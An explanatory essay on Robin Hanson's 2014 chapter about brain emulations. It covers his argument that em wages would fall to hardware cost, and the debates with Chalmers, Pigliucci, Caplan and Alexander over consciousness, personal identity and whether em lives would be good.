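# Robin Hanson's "What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?" and Its Critics

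## What the 2014 chapter describes and why em wages fall

A brain emulation is a hypothetical computer copy of a human mind. *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), a twelve-page book chapter by the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University, assumes that such copies exist and asks what sort of society these "ems", as he calls them, would form. The chapter appeared in *Intelligence Unbound*, a collection on uploaded and machine minds edited by the philosopher Russell Blackford and the writer Damien Broderick. Hanson worked on the em scenario for more than twenty years, in essays, talks and finally a long book. The scenario's central claim is that ems would do almost every job, for pay that barely covers the cost of the computers they run on.

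An em is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at a futurist conference called the Singularity Summit, Hanson (2012) listed three requirements for making one. Computers must be fast, cheap and able to do a great many calculations at once. Scanners must record a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail. Scientists must have a good model of each type of brain cell, which gives the cell's output signals and internal changes for any signals it receives. An engineer would then match every cell in the scan to the model for its type, connect the models in the pattern of the original brain, and run the result. If the scan and the models are good enough, the em would respond to any input as the original brain would, so it could hold a conversation or accept a job if given enough reason to.

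Making an em doesn't require understanding how thinking works. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explains this to Horgan by comparing it to moving an old program to a new machine. A programmer can watch the program, guess how it works and write a new version, or can write an emulator, software that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. Ems come from the second approach, so their makers could copy a mind long before they could redesign one.

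### The chapter's place in Hanson's work

The idea first appears on Hanson's list of publications in 1994, in "If Uploads Come First", an article for the magazine *Extropy*. The chapter, which the list marks as edited rather than peer reviewed, followed in August 2014, and the book, *The Age of Em*, in June 2016. Critics have mostly responded to the book. By April 2022, Hanson counted 151 citations of the book and three of the chapter.

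His method hardly changed over those years. Hanson (2009), in *The economics of brain emulations*, complained that technologists may foresee a device in some detail and then predict its social effects from amateur intuitions about society. His remedy is to assume the device and use standard social science to predict its effects. In the chapter's abstract he calls this a "somewhat unusual approach" and says that he also uses common sense and projects trends. In 2012 he told his audience that he was trying to be conservative and was not aiming to be original. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review of the book, also identifies its core method as applying current social science to a future scenario.

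Hanson relies on three simplifying assumptions. He assumes that ems are the first cheap form of human-level AI, as he told Klein in *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. He looks at a period after the first upheaval has settled. He also treats each em as a sealed box, so nobody can extract the musical part of a mind, splice two minds together, or merge two copies that have drifted apart. In the 2012 talk, he expected these things to become possible eventually but set them aside. The sealed box is important to his argument because an em that nobody can take apart remains psychologically human. It still gossips, falls in love and worries about status, so theories about humans can still be applied to it.

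### Life among the ems

The chapter opens with the question of why anyone should think about ems now, then covers em life, culture, identity, inequality, war and clans. In its best-known image, em cities are probably toxic to ordinary humans, who control most of the rest of the Earth and mostly live in comfort on their investments in the em economy.

Hanson explained the cities more fully in a 2014 io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Most ems would do desk jobs in virtual offices, where they could meet without moving the hardware that holds their brains. This would remove much of the traffic congestion that limits the size of human cities. He pictured a few huge, tall, hot cities full of computers, with about half their volume taken up by pipes for cooling fluid. Humans would have little reason to visit and might not be able to do so safely.

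Humans' comfort depends on owning property. In the 2012 talk Hanson argued that people could no longer live on wages, but that real estate and shares would grow with a very fast-growing economy, so a small initial stake could soon provide a good income. He was blunter with io9 about people who own nothing, saying that they may or may not get charity from other humans, and that charity from ems might consist mainly of the chance to become one. The abstract's "mostly" could therefore leave out many people, since how many humans live comfortably depends on how widely they hold assets when the change comes.

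In the chapter, Hanson sums up em culture by saying that em lives might differ from ours as much as ours differ from farmers' lives, or farmers' lives from foragers'. The talk gives some details. Firms would scan the smartest, most conscientious and most adaptable workers they could find, so ems would be within the human range but not typical of it. Employers would want few children, since copying a trained adult is quicker. The numbers of men and women might be very unequal. Ems would probably work more and sleep less than people do, and would spend most of their leisure in virtual reality.

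The chapter's discussion of identity concerns what philosophers would call social identity, the things people take pride in and present themselves as. Whether an em is the person scanned is a separate puzzle. Hanson expects ems to care less about their individual personalities and abilities and more about belonging to a particular team, because so many of them are copies of the same people. In the talk, he supposed that about 300 humans supply most of an em population in the trillions. If George is one of those humans, everyone knows his history, temper and tastes, even if they have never met this particular copy. An em is then distinguished by its team rather than by being George.

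If friends copied themselves separately and in different numbers, it would be unclear which copy was whose friend, or whom to invite to a party. In 2012, Hanson proposed copying whole teams of perhaps a hundred or a thousand together, including friends and lovers, and ending or retiring them together. A team would seldom contain two copies of the same person, because that would feel odd.

In the chapter, Hanson expects wealth to be more unequal among ems because they can live so long, and he gives the reasoning in the talk. He compared how unevenly different things are distributed using a power law, a formula in which one number, alpha, describes how much of the total is in large units. When alpha is one, the total is spread evenly across all sizes; above one, most of it is in small units, and below one, in a few giants. Firms and cities today have an alpha near one. Personal wealth is more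 evenly spread because rich people die and their heirs seldom do as well, whereas firms and cities can last indefinitely, as ems could. In 2012 the richest person held roughly 50 billion dollars, about 0.02 percent of the world's wealth, and Hanson projected that the richest individual in his scenario would hold 3 percent, 150 times that share. He attributed the figure to "some simple stats" that he did not show, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

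The chapter has a section on war and another on clans, but of the two, the abstract includes a forecast only for clans. A clan is the set of all ems copied from one original human. Hanson expects clans to coordinate in showing off the abilities their members share, while each em tries to show its own identity, its abilities and its loyalty as a team player. This division makes sense because an employer can judge how good a lawyer George is from the records of all the George copies, and only needs to ask this one how well it works with others.

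Elsewhere Hanson also gives clans an economic role. He told io9 that ems could trust their clans more than any other group, so clans might become the strongest unit of social organisation. They might negotiate and invest for their members, and offer life coaching based on the experience of millions of near-identical copies. In the talk he added that if a copy does harm and then ends, a court could hold the rest of the clan legally responsible, which would give the clan a motive to police its members.

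### Why the wage falls

Hanson gave io9 a compact formula for em pay. The wage for each type of job must fall to the sum of three costs:

wage = hardware + (training ÷ number of trained copies) + premium

Hardware is the cost of renting and running enough computing power for one em brain. Training is the cost of teaching one em the job, a cost shared by all its trained copies. The premium is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for that type of work.

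As an invented example, suppose hardware costs 1,000 dollars a year, training costs 500,000 dollars, and the premium is 20 dollars. Each copy works for one year, so that year's pay has to cover its whole share of the training cost.

| Copies sharing the training | Training cost per copy | Wage for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 dollars | 501,020 dollars |
| 1,000 | 500 dollars | 1,520 dollars |
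| 1,000,000 | 50 cents | 1,020.50 dollars |

If an em has a million copies, an education that cost half a million dollars adds 50 cents to each copy's wage. The wage is near subsistence because nearly all the rest pays for the hardware an em needs to stay in existence.

The entry of new copies pushes the wage to the level the formula gives. Suppose firms are paying 5,000 dollars a year for the same work. Anyone with the right to copy a trained em can rent another computer, start another copy and make a profit of almost 4,000 dollars. As others do the same, the number of workers grows and employers can offer less. Copying stops being worthwhile only when the wage has fallen to about 1,020 dollars. If it fell lower, copies could not pay for their hardware, their numbers would shrink, and the wage would recover.

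Human workers, by contrast, take about two decades to raise and then need training one at a time. In his 2012 talk, Hanson argued that this limits growth in today's economy. Factories can make machines very quickly, but a worker with a thousand machines is not much more productive than a worker with five hundred. Workers are the scarce input, and with ems, factories could make workers too. Economists call an economy Malthusian when the number of workers can grow faster than output and push wages down to subsistence, after Thomas Malthus, who argued around 1800 that human populations tend to do this. In Hanson's version, the workforce grows by copying ems onto new computers rather than through births, and he says the result holds when "we can make lots of em computers fast".

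Human wages would also have to fall to the cost of the machines that compete with them. In the invented example, an accountant would have to live on about 1,020 dollars a year. The economy as a whole would still grow richer. When an audience member asked Hanson how wages could fall while the economy grew fast, he answered that the population would rise much faster than wages fell. If pay drops to a tenth while the number of workers grows a thousandfold, total pay grows a hundredfold.

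The premium is the least settled part of the formula. The phrase "two productive ems" seems to imply that a single supplier could demand more. If one clan contains the only first-rate tax lawyers and bargains as a unit, a million copies of the same lawyer need not bid against one another. Their wage would fall only as far as competition from the next-best clan forces it. This case is not far-fetched, since Hanson himself expects each task to have a limited number of sources. He partly answers the problem in a remark on "open source" ems, who let anyone copy them and will do almost any job for the price of their hardware. A better worker could then charge extra only for the difference in the value of their work. If a top lawyer's work is worth 300 dollars a year more than an open-source em's, the extra pay should be about 300 dollars. This limits the premium, but the limit is high in any trade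 where talent varies a lot. The formula is most reliable for jobs that several clans do about equally well.

### What speed costs, and what rest costs

An em can run faster or slower than a human brain. Hanson told io9 that running a mind twice as fast would take hardware costing twice as much. Each second of an em's experience takes a fixed amount of calculation, so an em at double speed needs twice as much calculation per second of real time. Brain cells all work at once, so an engineer can speed up an em by spreading the simulated cells over more processors. In the talk, Hanson said it was reasonable to assume that cost rises in proportion to speed, up to perhaps ten million times human speed. On his figures, an em at a million times human speed costs a billion times as much to run as one at a thousandth of human speed.

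So an hour of thinking costs the same at any speed. At the invented price, an em running a thousand times faster than a human costs a million dollars per calendar year but does a thousand years of work in that time, which is still 1,000 dollars for each year it experiences. Speed is therefore worth buying for any job that benefits from it. Hanson's example in 2012 was a firm of 341 people in which every four employees have a boss, every four bosses have another, and so on up. The top 21 managers spend most of their time in meetings with each other. Replacing them with one manager running 21 times as fast would eliminate those meetings for about the same hardware bill.

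Hanson's typical office em runs about a thousand times faster than a human. He got that number by assuming that a mind becomes too inflexible to be useful after a few subjective centuries, and that a career should fit within the time the em economy takes to double.

Land makes speed somewhat more expensive than the simple rule implies. Signals travel no faster than light, and a very fast em notices delays that a human would not. Hanson estimates that ems at 16 times human speed can share a virtual room without noticeable lag if their hardware is within about 1,000 kilometres. At 256 times human speed the limit is about 60 kilometres, and at 16 million times it is about a metre. Fast ems would therefore crowd into city centres and pay more for land there.

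Rest affects the wage more than speed does. An em that works eight hours a day and rests for sixteen occupies its hardware the whole time, so each hour of work takes three hours of hardware. A copy that starts fresh, works for eight hours and then ends takes only one. If hardware costs 1,000 dollars a year, or about 11 cents an hour, an hour of work costs about 34 cents with the em that rests and 11 cents with the copy. Hanson considered this saving so large that most em workers would be such copies, usually called spurs.

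This sum must also count the original's rest, because a spur starts fresh only if the em it was copied from has slept. But one rested original can supply any number of spurs. In Hanson's example, a plumber becomes a thousand copies each morning, and each copy does a two-hour job. Then 999 of them end, and the last enjoys the remainder of the day, so it remembers a life of two-hour working days. The copies use 2,022 hours of hardware time for 2,000 hours of plumbing, so rest adds only about 1%.

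Whether ending a spur is a death is a question about personal identity, but the costs are the same either way. Employers who found it distasteful, or whose workers did, could cheaply retire the copy to a slower speed instead. A retired copy running at a thousandth of human speed costs a thousandth as much, or one dollar a year in the example, and experiences a little under nine hours each year. Interest on a modest fund could pay for this indefinitely. Hanson named low interest rates and upheavals such as wars or revolutions as the main threats to this arrangement.

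Spurs also strengthen the argument that wages will fall. An em that rests sixteen hours a day has to charge about three times as much per hour as a spur with the same skills, just to cover its hardware costs. Where a job can be divided into short tasks, competition will push pay down toward the spur's rate. Pay for work that needs weeks of continuous memory is better protected, because what a spur has learned is lost when it ends.

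### Minimum wages and the low-regulation assumption

When io9 asked Hanson about a minimum wage for ems, he agreed that it could force pay up but gave two reasons to doubt that it would last. A jurisdiction with such a law would be at a disadvantage in a very competitive world. And the further the legal minimum rose above the natural wage, the more eagerly businesspeople would evade it by using hidden copies of themselves, so the law might need draconian enforcement.

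In the invented example, a minimum wage of 10,000 dollars makes each lawful em cost its employer nearly ten times what a competitor abroad pays, and each hidden copy saves almost 9,000 dollars a year. Employers can move the work easily, because an em can be sent over a communication line as data. But Hanson's argument here is a judgement about politics, and it has less support than the formula. Governments could remove the disadvantage by agreeing on a common rule, and a state that licensed large computers might catch hidden copies more easily than states now catch undeclared workers. Hanson allowed for this in 2012, when he said that only very draconian global intervention could stop wages from falling.

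The exchange depends on an assumption Hanson makes throughout his work on ems, that regulation is light. He gives two reasons for it, which support different conclusions. The first is convenience, since economists best understand supply and demand without interference, and Hanson thinks people need to know what is likely "if we do nothing" before they decide what to change. On this reasoning, the wage formula is a baseline, and a minimum wage is one of the changes that could be compared with it.

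His other reason for the baseline is a prediction that if most human governments are slow and cautious about the first ems, the em economy will flourish in the few places that welcome them, and those places will soon dominate the world. Regulation would survive mainly where it helps a place compete, as with property rules that encourage invention or auctions that put city land to its best use. This makes the baseline a forecast, but it depends on em economies growing too fast for other places to respond effectively.

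The assumption matters most at the step where high pay attracts more copies. A minimum wage leaves the incentive to copy in place, and that incentive works against it. A binding limit on copies would restrict supply directly. If the law allowed only ten thousand tax lawyers, and the limit was enforced, their wage would settle at whatever employers would pay for the ten-thousandth, however cheap the hardware became.

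## Whether an emulation is conscious and is the person scanned

The wage argument would be just as strong if ems felt nothing, because an employer pays for what an em does, and an em does what its original would do. Whether the em is conscious and whether the original person has survived are separate questions. The chapter's discussion of identity is about a third question, what ems believe they are.

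Whether an em is conscious and whether it is the person scanned are separate questions. Suppose a company freezes and slices the brain of a tax lawyer, Ana, which destroys it, and starts two ems from the scan. Both wake up remembering the waiting room. One goes to work for a law firm and the other for a tax office. Perhaps both are conscious and neither is Ana. According to an essay in Nautilus, philosophers who discuss the nature of the mind often ignore what makes a person persist over time, because philosophy is divided into subfields.

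### Consciousness

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), published in the same volume as Hanson's chapter, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that uploads can be conscious. He contrasts biological theorists, who think only living tissue can be conscious, with functionalists, who think the right pattern of causes and effects is enough, whatever it is made of. He leans towards functionalism. Nobody can explain how silicon could produce experience, but the same is true of neurons.

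His main argument imagines replacing a brain bit by bit with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the old parts did. The person's behaviour never changes, and that includes what she says about her experience. Chalmers sees three things that could happen to her consciousness:

- It vanishes suddenly. Then one replacement made the difference, and an engineer could divide that part into ten smaller ones and repeat the test. Eventually a single neuron, or less, would have to switch off a whole mind.
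- It fades. Then at some stage the person might see only in black and white while naming every colour correctly and insisting that nothing had changed.
- It stays. Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible, and concludes that the finished upload is conscious too.

If he is right, both of Ana's ems are conscious, and their experiences are alike until their surroundings differ. But the argument assumes perfect replacement parts, while Hanson's scenario needs only ems good enough to do the work. The argument therefore supports the consciousness of a slightly inaccurate em less strongly, although it would be odd if small errors removed all of the em's experience without affecting its competence as a tax lawyer.

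Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science, replies to Chalmers in the next chapter of the volume. Among other things, he criticises the use of the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a simple idealised computer can carry out any procedure that consists of following mechanical rules. Pigliucci (2013) had already complained in a blog post that people treat the thesis as a proof that the mind is a computation. The thesis doesn't prove this, because it leaves open whether everything a brain does is such a procedure. But Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on such a proof. He grants that if a computer could not reproduce a neuron's behaviour, there could be no computer copy of the brain, and he assumes that it can. If that assumption is false, Ana's ems would not behave like Ana, and Hanson's scenario would fail whether or not ems were conscious.

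Pigliucci also warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing. A computer model of rain is not wet, and a model of photosynthesis makes no food. Chalmers replies that some properties, such as wetness, depend on material, while others depend on organisation, which is why a simulated computer really is a computer. The rain example can't show which kind of property consciousness is, whereas the replacement argument at least gives a reason to think it depends on organisation.

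Pigliucci has a better point about materials. Neurons grow, form connections and respond to chemical signals, and most substances can't do these things. Only experiments can show whether silicon neurons could work as well. John Danaher, who went through the chapter premise by premise for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, agrees that nobody knows which features of the brain a copy must reproduce. He notes that engineers can build an artificial heart because everything a heart does is visible from outside. As Danaher reconstructs it, Pigliucci's argument concludes that conscious uploads are impossible. That conclusion is too strong, since not knowing how to build something doesn't show that nobody could build it.

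The philosopher Nicholas Agar treats this uncertainty as a bet, which he calls Searle's Wager. John Searle argued that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, and if he is right, a person who uploads destructively dies. Agar thinks she also gives up a lot, because a society able to upload people could probably offer long, healthy biological lives too. Suppose Ana values her biological future at 100 units, a future as an upload at 120, and death at 0. Uploading is the better bet only if her chance of surviving it is above 83 percent. If she is dying and her biological future is worth only one unit, a chance of just under 1 percent is enough. *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014), a blog reply to the chapter, expresses its writer's reluctance to undergo a destructive scan, then turns to the deathbed case. By Agar's reasoning, healthy people have good reason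 to refuse uploading, and the dying are likely volunteers.

### Survival when two copies wake

Even a conscious em with all of Ana's memories might be someone else. Chalmers argues that if someone killed him and spared a twin who matched him molecule for molecule, he would still be dead, so having the same organisation is not enough to make someone the same person.

His argument for pessimism starts from a scan that leaves the brain unharmed. After Dave is scanned, there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the original body and DigiDave in the computer.

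1. When the brain survives, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain.
3. So nobody survives a destructive scan as the upload.

An optimist can deny the second premise by holding that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. Dave then survives as BioDave while BioDave exists, and otherwise as DigiDave. Ana's case is harder for this view, because her two ems continue her equally closely. If the company had started only one, that em would have been Ana. Starting another in a different building would mean that neither was Ana, or that which one was Ana depended on some arbitrary detail. Chalmers notes that some people already find it unacceptable for survival to depend on such outside facts.

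Denying the first premise brings a different problem. If both ems are Ana, they must be the same person, yet one is at a law firm and the other at a tax office. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the case as fission, an idea he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ana would be identical to neither em but would survive as both, and survival would be what matters. This view fits her case well, although it leaves open which em would own her house.

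Pigliucci reaches the pessimistic conclusion without these complications. He argues that destroying the original can't turn a copy into the original, so a destructive upload is suicide, and Captain Kirk dies every time he uses the transporter in *Star Trek*. On this view, Ana died in the scanner, no matter how many ems the company started. Danaher objects that Chalmers had already made the same argument, and that Pigliucci ignores the opposing argument from gradual uploading.

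In that case, a surgeon replaces 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months.

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's.
2. If every step preserves the person, so does the whole series.
3. So the fully artificial Dave is Dave.

Anyone who rejects the first premise must say that a small replacement can kill, even if the surgeon replaces only one neuron at each step. Anyone who says instead that Dave survives only to a degree must explain why the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain doesn't slowly kill everyone. Chalmers then speeds the process up from years to hours to seconds, and asks why doing it all at once should be different. He thinks the pessimist's best answer is that the intermediate stages matter, as they may for a ship whose owner replaces one plank at a time, and that a duplicate built from scratch lacks them.

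Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. His argument for gradual uploading applies to at most the first em in a clan. If Ana had been uploaded gradually, the result would have been one em, which the company would then have copied. Hanson's economy gets nearly all its workers by copying, and each new copy raises the problem of branching again.

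Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, also writing in the volume, are pessimistic about gradual uploading too, because they think it raises exactly the same issues as instant uploading. If they are right, Chalmers's sequence can also be used to argue against gradual uploading. Someone who is sure that Ana can't move instantly from an operating table to a computer, and who sees no difference in principle between an instant move and a quick series of steps, should doubt that she can get there in steps.

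In his chapter, Mark Walker tries to remove the problem of branching by distinguishing a type, such as a novel, from its tokens, the printed copies. Two copies of *Emma* are different objects, but each is *Emma*. In the same way, both ems could be Ana without being each other. But the ems keep changing. After ten years in different jobs, they may have different skills, friends and politics, so Walker needs a rule for when they stop being copies of one person. The comparison also does little to explain what an individual em can lose, since a printed book has no experiences.

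Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this sort. The leading theories of personal identity treat a mind as a particular thing, and so does Chalmers, so Goldwater considers Chalmers's argument unsound. Wang says in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* that consciousness depends on energy-using processes in one particular physical system, so nobody can copy or move it. An unconscious upload would then be pointless, and a conscious one would have its own consciousness rather than Ana's.

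Philosophers disagree widely on this. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter. Thirty-eight percent accepted or leaned towards calling it survival, and 31 percent death. Sixty-seven percent of those who thought psychological continuity makes a person the same over time chose survival, compared with 12 percent of those who favoured a biological view.

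### What the ems take themselves to be

Whatever philosophers decide, each of Ana's ems will have to tell her new colleagues who she is. Hanson forecasts that she will name her team and leave her clan to advertise the skills all Anas share.

Shared history would still matter within the clan. In his *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander imagines a bar where the customers and the bartender are all copies of Elon Musk. Some branched off in 2105 and others in 2120, so they have the same childhood but different later memories. A stranger who had met many Musks would know roughly what to talk about with a new one, but would still need to know when that copy branched off.

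These predictions are about behaviour, so they hold even if ems have no experience at all. An unconscious em would name its team just as readily as a conscious one. An em's loyalty to its team also does not show whether the person scanned survived.

### A few dozen volunteers

In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson mentions the questions of whether an em is an empty machine and whether it is "me or someone else", and tells his audience that he will ignore them to guess what would happen. His forecast doesn't depend on the answers, because a few dozen willing people would be enough to start the em economy, whatever everyone else believed. If only one person in a hundred million agreed to a scan, a world of eight billion would supply eighty. Firms could copy those eighty as often as they liked, and people who thought that uploading was death would have to compete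 with the copies.

The volunteers must also be good at their jobs. If few of the best tax lawyers agreed to be scanned, pay for that work would fall more slowly.

The argument is strong as a forecast because it doesn't depend on the volunteers being right, but for the same reason it gives no one grounds to volunteer. If ems are unconscious, the economy could grow enormously while its workers experienced nothing, and only the remaining humans would benefit. If ems are conscious but are new people, they would benefit, but the volunteers would have died to create them.

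### Caplan's charge

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, doubts that Hanson really leaves these questions open. In a review on Econlib, an economics website, he wrote that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind" and builds *The Age of Em* on the assumption that ems are as human as we are. He pointed out that the book says very little about biological humans and uses "your descendants" to mean ems. He thought an agnostic would have given each group half the book.

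In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson called these "complaints about language and emphasis". He argued that a book would be unreadable if it replaced every "people" with a phrase about machines that act like humans, and that giving biological humans equal space would have made the book very short, because little happens to them during the em era.

Caplan replied on Econlib that, in Hanson's account, humans become fabulously rich almost overnight. He asked how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to religion and status. He argued that ignoring these questions makes sense only if ems are conscious.

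Hanson's defence of his language works for his forecasts, because a prediction that ems will gossip is only about their behaviour. His defence of the emphasis is weaker, because sudden universal wealth is an obvious subject for a social scientist. Calling ems "descendants" also invites readers to care about them as they would about grandchildren, which does depend on ems being conscious.

Hanson also takes a side elsewhere. In a dispute with Caplan on Econlib (2012), he maintained that a mind is literally a signal processor. In a comment on Econlib (2016), he wrote that Caplan's horror at the em future made sense only to people who shared Caplan's "strange conviction" about which creatures count. Caplan therefore seems right about what Hanson believes. That belief isn't a premise of the wage argument, but any claim that the em world would be good depends on it.

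### Ending a spur

If most em workers are spurs, a great many copies end every day. In his talk, Hanson compares a spur to someone who goes to a party knowing that they won't remember it. This person could think, "I'm about to die", because tomorrow's person will have no memory of tonight, or they could expect to go on and forget the party. A spur could likewise see itself as a new creature with a short life, or as part of a longer-lived one that won't remember this part. Hanson predicts that spurs will take the second, more comfortable view "because it helps them get along".

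The two cases are similar with respect to memory. Suppose the law firm's Ana makes a spur at eight in the morning and it ends at ten. The Ana who continues remembers everything up to eight and nothing of the spur's two hours, just as the partygoer remembers everything up to the party. If survival requires only psychological continuity, each loses just a few hours. But the partygoer's brain lasts through the night, while the spur stops and a separate em continues. Someone who thinks a person needs the same brain to survive can enjoy the party and still regard the spur's end as a death. The comparison therefore relies on a view about identity, a subject Hanson set aside.

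A small change to the case strengthens Hanson's argument. Instead of making a spur, the firm could run Ana for two hours and then reset the same computer to her state at eight. The hardware then survives, as the brain does at the party. It is hard to believe that Ana's life depends on whether the firm uses that computer or the one beside it.

The answer to what the spur stands to lose also depends on whether someone asks before or after the copying. At eight, before the copying, Ana can expect to continue, whatever happens to the spur. By ten, the spur has had experiences and perhaps formed plans that nobody will carry forward. Her agreement at eight doesn't show that the spur loses nothing at ten. The loss is small if the spur spent the two hours on a tax return, but a copy that ended after ten years could lose a marriage.

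Hanson also wrote an essay called "Is Forgotten Party Death?", which Alexander describes as "typically disquieting". Alexander thinks that whether its conclusion is true is "almost irrelevant" to what would happen, because some ems will accept it and they will be the ones who volunteer for short tasks. He suggests that an em with a thousand living copies might feel that ending is like delegating to another version of itself. This would explain why spurs were calm even if each was about to die, just as soldiers sometimes accept death because their regiment will go on.

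## Whether em lives would be good

Suppose that ems are conscious, as any claim that their lives are good requires. Hanson never sets out his case formally, but passages from his book that Caplan quotes on Econlib, together with the summary in Alexander's *Book Review*, contain four claims about em life:

1. Ems can live in virtual reality, where they need not suffer hunger, disease, grime or pain.
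2. Firms copy people who like hard work, so long hours suit them.
3. Most ems are poor, so being poor doesn't bring low status.
4. An em that can no longer compete for work can retire at a slow speed, cheaply and indefinitely.

Hanson's argument also depends on the value judgment that a life is good if it is comfortable and the one living it is content. Alexander mostly disputes this judgment, while Caplan disputes Hanson's factual claims.

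Ems earn barely enough to cover their hardware, but their poverty is unusual because a virtual penthouse costs little more than a virtual slum. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book on his blog Bayesian Investor, thinks it is at least as plausible to call ems rich people with high living expenses as to call them poor. A poor em still lacks free time, because somebody has to pay for its hardware during every idle hour.

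Hanson also notes that almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. Caplan replied that this would hardly comfort a middle-class parent whose child was going to be poor. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that he was pointing out a relevant fact and had not told anyone not to worry.

### Retirement on ten dollars

In Alexander's example, running an em at human speed costs $100 a year, and the em has saved $10. Running it at a thousandth of that speed costs 10 cents a year, which is what $10 earns at 1 percent interest. The em can keep running on the interest alone, and experiences about a week for every twenty calendar years.

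This retirement may be shorter than it sounds. Hanson expects the em era to last only a calendar year or two, which a retired em would experience as about 9 to 18 hours. He says little about what follows. Alexander jokes that a war among faster beings would probably destroy the data centres within what the retiree would experience as a couple of minutes.

But 1 percent is a very low return in an economy that doubles every month, the rate Hanson assumes in the book. If the em's savings grew as fast as the economy, 10 dollars would earn another 10 in the first month. That is more than the 8.33 dollars a month at full human speed costs, so the em could retire without slowing down. Its comfort depends mostly on whether ems can own shares, and Caplan thinks they will own nothing.

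Alexander describes similar tricks for holidays. A firm could give an em one good holiday and start every later copy from the moment the em returned to work. Each copy would begin refreshed, but we could learn little from its happy memories about the life ahead of it. Hanson's thousand plumbers likewise remember a life of two-hour working days, but together they spend nearly all their hours plumbing. If welfare depends on how each hour feels, theirs depends almost entirely on whether they enjoy plumbing.

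### Leisure, love and stray thoughts

Alexander accepts most of the forecast but dislikes the result. The society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which engineers its people to be content, also has low crime, ample food and full employment. Alexander thinks the point of such novels is that "we have complicated values beyond material security". He concedes that a utilitarian, who judges a society by how happy its members are, would find it hard to object to people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day.

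Alexander also doubts that ems would keep the human traits that make Hanson's picture attractive. Hanson suggests that ems might suppress sexual desire with mind tweaks, small changes to the brain model that act like drugs. Alexander expects this to happen almost at once, since a high dose of an antidepressant can already do it. A tweak could act on one small region of the brain, and an em has no body to suffer side effects. Researchers could try each tweak on thousands of copies and reload any they damaged.

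Two other tweaks worry Alexander more. One is a permanent, precisely aimed stimulant. Suppose Ana, the tax lawyer, starts thinking about philosophy while drafting a contract. Instead of dismissing her, her employer can raise her dose until her mind stops drifting. The other is direct control of the brain's reward centres. If Ana controls her own, she can enjoy any task and needs no leisure. Alexander thinks that if her employer controls them, her condition is far more abject than slavery.

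Alexander believes that competition would push ems towards what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he draws from the writer Nick Land. He imagines a battery company that replaces its workers with robots and its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Banks replace its human shareholders, and its only customers are trucks carrying materials to other companies. The economy keeps growing, but nobody benefits. He sees almost no interesting difference between this and an em world that makes full use of tweaks.

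Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that these human traits are useful. Breaks make workers more productive, whatever their motivation. A wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities. Love and sex help people form relationships, and workers who build relationships often do better than colleagues who attend only to their task. Evolution kept these traits because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects firms to adapt them rather than discard them. He added that most of the people we celebrate are workaholics, and that Alexander, a psychiatrist who also writes long essays, is the sort of worker an em economy would copy.

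The point about breaks is weaker for ems than for humans. In the book, Hanson reports that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 percent a minute and that rest restores it ten times as fast. A human needs a six-minute break after an hour's work. But an employer of ems can end the tired copy after an hour and start a fresh one, and Hanson predicts that many spurs will last about that long. Only jobs that need continuous memory would still require breaks.

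His point about wandering minds and friendships is stronger, at least for managers, researchers and others who have to notice things nobody asked them to look for. It applies less to a copy that spends two hours on a tax return. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that a small improvement to one em could spread through a whole industry, because firms would copy the improved version. To survive in a given kind of job, a trait therefore has to do more good than harm there, and being useful in general may not be enough.

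People may admire a workaholic surgeon who thinks of little but surgery, but that surgeon could still fall in love or take up the cello. Alexander fears minds that can't want anything but work. Hanson doesn't claim to rule out such minds in the long term, and says it is reasonable to worry about what we will lose.

### Docility and slavery

Caplan thinks employers would treat ems much worse than Hanson expects. In his June 2016 review he asked why they wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life, and threaten them with hunger, pain or death. Hanson had argued in the book that employers today hardly ever use pain, so it probably doesn't motivate skilled workers well. Caplan objected that free workers would quit if hurt, but slaves can't. He noted that Stalin's nuclear scientists did very skilled work while afraid of execution.

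Hanson answered that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong, and that slaves are not known for high productivity. According to research he had read, threats of pain help only with the most routine and physical work. Employers who want creativity, careful thought or initiative use other incentives. He thought the best guide to ems was the few hundred most productive people alive, and asked who believed that torture would improve their work. Ems could still be more submissive than we are, but men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we understand those men by analogy with ourselves.

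Caplan then estimated that if ems were robot-like slaves, at least 90 percent of the book's details were wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and reported the result in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. Caplan judged 23 quotations from the parts on economics, organisation and sociology, and lowered his estimate to 80 percent. Hanson set aside four judgements, two because he thought Caplan had misread the text, one because it concerned the meaning of a word, and one because Caplan had said he couldn't judge. Of the remaining 19 quotations, Caplan disagreed with 12, or 63 percent. Six of those disagreements came from his belief that ems would be robot-like. Without those six, Hanson put the figure at 31 percent.

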